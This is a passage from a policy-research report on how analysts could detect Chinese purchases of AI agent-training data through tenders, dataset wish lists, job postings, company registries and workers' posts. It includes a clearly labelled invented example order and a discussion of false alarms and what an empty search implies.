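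The best-tested tender records come from the army, which has its own purchasing rules but also advertises for commercial suppliers. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the army awarded in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the notices with keyword searches and language models, checked a sample by hand, and looked up the more frequent winners in company registries and on their websites. Of the 1,560 winners named, 338 won at least two contracts, and nearly three-quarters of those did not report any state ownership.

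Only 2,090 of the notices include a price. Those total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, so the method can detect fairly small purchases. But McFaul and colleagues had no access to classified contracts, were missing a set of notices from early 2023, and found the ownership of many companies hard to determine.

Award notices give little detail about the product, so Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 of the army's requests for proposals from the same two years. They found the requests strikingly explicit, probably because the army wants to attract companies it has not worked with before. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months.

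One request was for a system that would coordinate autonomous military equipment, support deep reinforcement learning, and give feedback on simulations. It shows that a Chinese buyer will describe something like an RL environment in public, though this one was not for office software.

There are about three requests for every award notice, so an analyst may often learn what a buyer wanted but not who supplied it. The requests have also disappeared from the internet, so Probasco and colleagues cite no individual documents, and readers cannot check their interpretation. CSET, where all of these researchers work, had posted online the raw contract data for an earlier study of the Chinese army. An analyst looking for data purchases would need to save each notice as it appeared.

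### Beijing's list of wanted datasets

Beijing's city government publishes lists of datasets that organisations want. The third list for 2026, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, has 65 entries. Each gives the content, the intended use, the main data fields and the quality required, but not the buyer or the price.

An analyst might occasionally be able to guess who wrote an entry, because some have had so little editing. One, for data from a particular model of robot arm, says that "Party B", the usual contract term for a supplier, recorded the data on its own equipment, and it reads as though someone copied it from an existing offer. Another names the diagnostic system of a generator manufacturer, Dongfang Electric. An entry on photographs of tongues, for traditional Chinese medicine, ends with a stray question that translates roughly as "Will this do?"

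Most entries on the list are for medicine, with 19, or for robots and "world models", with 16. World models predict how physical surroundings change. Other entries cover dialects, satellite images, ship inspections and fight scenes for video generators. Only a few entries give quantities, such as 30,000 hours of dialect recordings.

Only entry 26 is explicitly for training a software agent. The buyer wants post-training data for an agent that draws up construction schedules, warns of delays and adjusts the plan. The data includes the names of building tasks, their required order, and a model's own outputs. Team leaders would label a trial batch, experts would label the rest, and the leaders would make random checks. This is probably agent-training data in the broad sense, but the entry lists no simulated software for the agent to practise in and no program to score the agent.

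Entry 54 is closest to how American developers order tasks. It is a request for difficult science and engineering problems with answers and worked solutions, and a specified model must get no more than 45 percent of them right. American buyers set similar limits on pass rates. A developer could use the problems for reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the answers, but the problems would train a model to reason, not to operate software.

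The categories are a poor guide for searching the list. Entry 54 is under audiovisual content, and five requests for computer-security logs are under energy and materials. Wuhan's 2026 list of datasets, which accompanies its subsidy form, is even less useful because it describes whole industries and the records that local projects could use.

A listed request may never lead to a purchase. An analyst might look for a resulting sale on the state-backed data exchanges, where companies trade datasets or register sales. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), about 20 percent of data transactions went through or were registered with official exchanges in 2024, up from under 5 percent in 2021. The exchanges don't publish detailed transaction figures, and the Commission's researcher could not open many of their likely web addresses,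 possibly because China blocks foreign visitors. A developer that wanted to keep an order private could sign an ordinary contract without using an exchange.

### Job advertisements

Developers' job advertisements are unusually informative because they have to say what skills are needed. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used a snapshot, taken on 23 June 2026, of postings from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. They inferred, for example, that ByteDance still runs models on Nvidia chips from its search for an engineer who knew Nvidia's software. They also found that every company except MiniMax was recruiting for coding or coding agents.

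The postings showed more about what companies were working on than about how much they were doing. Wu and colleagues could see that companies were interested in Chinese chips but not how many they used. Their paper reports nothing about purchases of training data.

ByteDance has advertised for someone to find and assess data suppliers, negotiate contracts and oversee delivery for the team that builds its main models. The advertisement mentions both start-ups and "leading data vendors", so ByteDance evidently buys data regularly. The advertisement doesn't name a supplier or an amount.

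The Tencent recruitment notice from Chengdu is more specific. One post is for labeling data that trains agents to plan tasks, use software tools and carry an exchange from one step to the next. Applicants need a degree and must be comfortable with Excel and Word. Other recruits label code, and Tencent also wants specialists in finance, law and medicine with master's degrees to write the rules and first examples, then train other teams. Some posts involve guiding outside suppliers.

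Chengdu is one of the original base cities, and this is the clearest sign of agent-related labeling in any of them. But the workers are on Tencent's own payroll, and the notice describes labeling text and related data, not building simulated software. Tencent planned to hire 150 people across all the posts and did not say how many would work on agents.

DeepSeek's job advertisements fit its habit of making its own data. In March 2026 it posted 17 openings, including one for an "Agent Data Evaluation Expert", according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026). By July it was also looking for a "Code Agent Data Engineer" to design difficult evaluation tasks, some involving finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) concludes that DeepSeek plans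 to build such an agent. That is plausible, but the advertisement doesn't explain the project's purpose, and a company also needs such tasks to test a model for dangerous abilities. The same round of hiring included a procurement team to buy chips and servers.

Large collections of job advertisements can take a long time to analyse. *Assessing China's AI Workforce* (Peterson, Luong and Feldgoise, 2023) found that 78 percent of the AI jobs in 58,228 advertisements were in three regions. The advertisements dated from spring 2021, but the paper came out in November 2023, and a warning of a large purchase would be useless if it arrived two and a half years late.

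### Traces around the vendor

A labeling company leaves its own traces when it grows. It recruits students, opens offices, collects subsidies and files reports with the company registry.

Local newspapers often cover the labeling industry. An article by 赵 and 陈 on the labeling boom in Guizhou names several companies and reports headcounts and recruitment at more than ten colleges. It also names two companies that won prizes for passing revenue thresholds, 梦动科技 and 世纪恒通. An analyst can therefore tell that both had large orders, but the article doesn't name any customers.

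Vocational courses and contests show which skills officials expect to need. The rules of a July 2026 skills contest in Shenzhen give a quarter of the theory marks to system design, including the concept of an agent and how several agents work together. But the contest is for people who build applications with generative AI, most of whom will never make training data.

The company registry lists a vendor's owners and registered capital, and annual reports usually include the number of employees with social insurance. A sudden rise in that number would suggest new orders, though it would not include subcontractors' employees. Companies have until the end of June to report on the previous year and can choose not to publish their revenue. Some foreign analysts have lost access to commercial databases that make these records easy to search.

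Workers' posts are the least studied trace. They might describe a task in more detail than any official document, since a worker who has spent a month writing rubrics for a cloned spreadsheet knows exactly what the product is, but that worker may not know who the customer is. For example, *Research Intern / Contractor*, a post by Jo on a Chinese forum for remote workers, advertises work on evaluating AI agents for a vendor called DeepReach, which says it serves "top LLM companies" but does not name them. Posts are also hard to verify and easy to delete, and a worker who identifies a customer may be breaking a contract.

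No single trace is strong evidence, so researchers often combine several. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025), a study of censorship and surveillance, draws on procurement documents, corporate filings, job postings and tests of AI models. This approach works well for a broad programme that leaves traces in many cities, but a single commercial order leaves far fewer.

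### An invented order

In this invented example, a private developer in Beijing orders 2,000 tasks in March from a private vendor in Hefei, another of the original base cities. The tasks involve using email, spreadsheets and accounting software, and the vendor builds the simulated programs and graders.

At American prices of $200 to $2,000 a task, the 2,000-task order would cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Chinese platforms pay experts 100 to 500 yuan a task, so their fees alone would total 200,000 to 1 million yuan. If software, checking and profit bring the price to 1,500 yuan a task, the contract would be worth 3 million yuan, or about $430,000, near the bottom of the American range.

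If each task takes ten hours of work, the vendor needs about 20 people for six months and delivers in September. The order is small compared with what the biggest American developers buy, but slightly larger than the 1,800 tasks Mercor used to improve GLM-4.7.

An analyst would find no tender. If the developer submitted its request for the city's list of wanted datasets, a description of the content could have appeared before March, but without the developer's name. In April the vendor might advertise for accountants to write "agent tasks" for a "leading model company". From that advertisement, an analyst could learn roughly what the order was for, and perhaps that it existed.

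During the summer a worker might describe the job online and guess who the customer was. In the autumn a newspaper might report that the vendor was expanding. If the city offered a prize like Guizhou's, 3 million yuan would matter only if the vendor was already close to a threshold. The following June, nine months after delivery, the registry might show 20 more employees. The files would be too small to notice in the official totals for the labeling cities.

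The analyst might therefore learn that a Hefei vendor was making agent tasks, but would need a leak or a lucky guess to identify the buyer. The quantity would probably stay hidden.

A much bigger order would be easier to see. For 50,000 tasks, the vendor would need about 500 people for the same six months and would receive 75 million yuan, more than Speechocean's largest customer spent in 2025. Hundreds of similar job advertisements in one city would stand out, and local officials would want to publicise the jobs. The developer could avoid this by splitting the order among 25 vendors in different cities.

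Suppose the buyer is a state-owned telecoms company that wants an agent for its own offices. If it held a public tender, the request would describe the tasks and probably say how many it wanted, and the award notice would name the vendor and usually the price. An analyst watching could have all four facts within about two months of the request, well before delivery. But the company could also include the tasks in a larger contract for an "intelligent office platform". The notice would then show the buyer and a total price, and the analyst could not separate out the tasks.

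If the private developer buys from an American vendor instead, Chinese local sources become almost useless. The vendor might advertise in English for accountants, again without naming its client. An analyst's best hope would be a leak like those Forbes and ChinaTalk obtained. It could name the buyer and perhaps the product, but it might come months after the model was finished.

| Source | Private developer, Chinese vendor | State-owned buyer, Chinese vendor | Private developer, American vendor |
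|---|---|---|---|
| Tender and award notices | Nothing | Up to all four facts, within about two months | Nothing |
| Lists of wanted datasets | Perhaps what, before the order | Perhaps what, before the order | Perhaps what, before the order |
| Vendor's job advertisements | Roughly what, within weeks | Roughly what, within weeks | Roughly what, within weeks |
| Buyer's job advertisements | That it buys data in general, at any time | That it buys data in general, at any time | That it buys data in general, at any time |
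| Courses and contests | Nothing about this order | Nothing about this order | Nothing |
| Local press | That the vendor is growing, after months | The same, and perhaps the buyer | Nothing |
| Company registry | The vendor's headcount, the next June | The vendor's headcount, the next June | Nothing |
| Workers' posts | Perhaps what, and a guess at the buyer, during the work | Perhaps what, and a guess at the buyer, during the work | Perhaps what, during the work |
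| Leaks to reporters | Any fact, but at great risk to the source | Any fact, but at great risk to the source | Perhaps the buyer and product, after months |

### False alarms

Robotics orders are the easiest to mistake for agent training, because robots and software agents learn in similar ways. Seven entries under world models and robots in the Beijing list mention trajectories (recorded paths or movements), and four require labels that show whether an attempt succeeded. One entry, for a robot that cares for old people and cooks dinner, combines recorded operations, the division of a task into steps, success labels and expert demonstrations, so an analyst who searched for those terms would find it.

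Orders for testing are harder to rule out, because a developer can use the same simulated office for testing or training and can switch between them after delivery. Both DeepSeek posts described above have "data" in the title and list evaluation among the duties. Security data is similarly ambiguous. The five sets of logs on the Beijing list are for detecting and responding to attacks, and a company could use them to build an ordinary alarm system or an agent that defends a network.

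The word "agent" is becoming less useful. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026) cites figures from the recruitment platform Zhaopin showing that agent-related job postings rose 455 percent year on year in the three weeks after the Spring Festival holiday. The rise followed the release of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Many of these employers probably want to use agents in their business rather than train them.

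Purchases are harder to detect when they are rare. Suppose that 1,000 notices and advertisements mention agents and ten of them concern real purchases of agent-training data. A search that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would produce about 59 leads, only nine of them real. A researcher could read 59 documents in a few days, but many would be too vague to show whether they concerned a real purchase.

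### When the search finds nothing

The more likely a search is to find a real purchase, the more an analyst should be reassured when it finds nothing. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a private developer has bought a large set of tasks, and a 10 percent chance that public traces would reveal such a purchase. If the search finds nothing, the analyst's 50 percent estimate should fall only to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95).

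For a state-owned buyer that normally holds tenders, the chance of finding a trace of a large purchase might be 80 percent. An empty search would then lower the estimated probability of a purchase from 50 to about 17 percent (0.1 ÷ 0.6). The percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases is real, so a search is most informative about buyers that are not leading developers of agents. None of the six Chinese developers that reports name as customers of American vendors has to publish its data orders as a public body would.

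A covert programme would be even harder to find. A developer could hide an order by building the tasks itself or describing them as office-software tests, and a state-owned company could buy from a subsidiary without a tender. If the government ordered the work in secret, the state-secrets exemption would mean that no award notice was published, and the 80 percent would fall towards zero.
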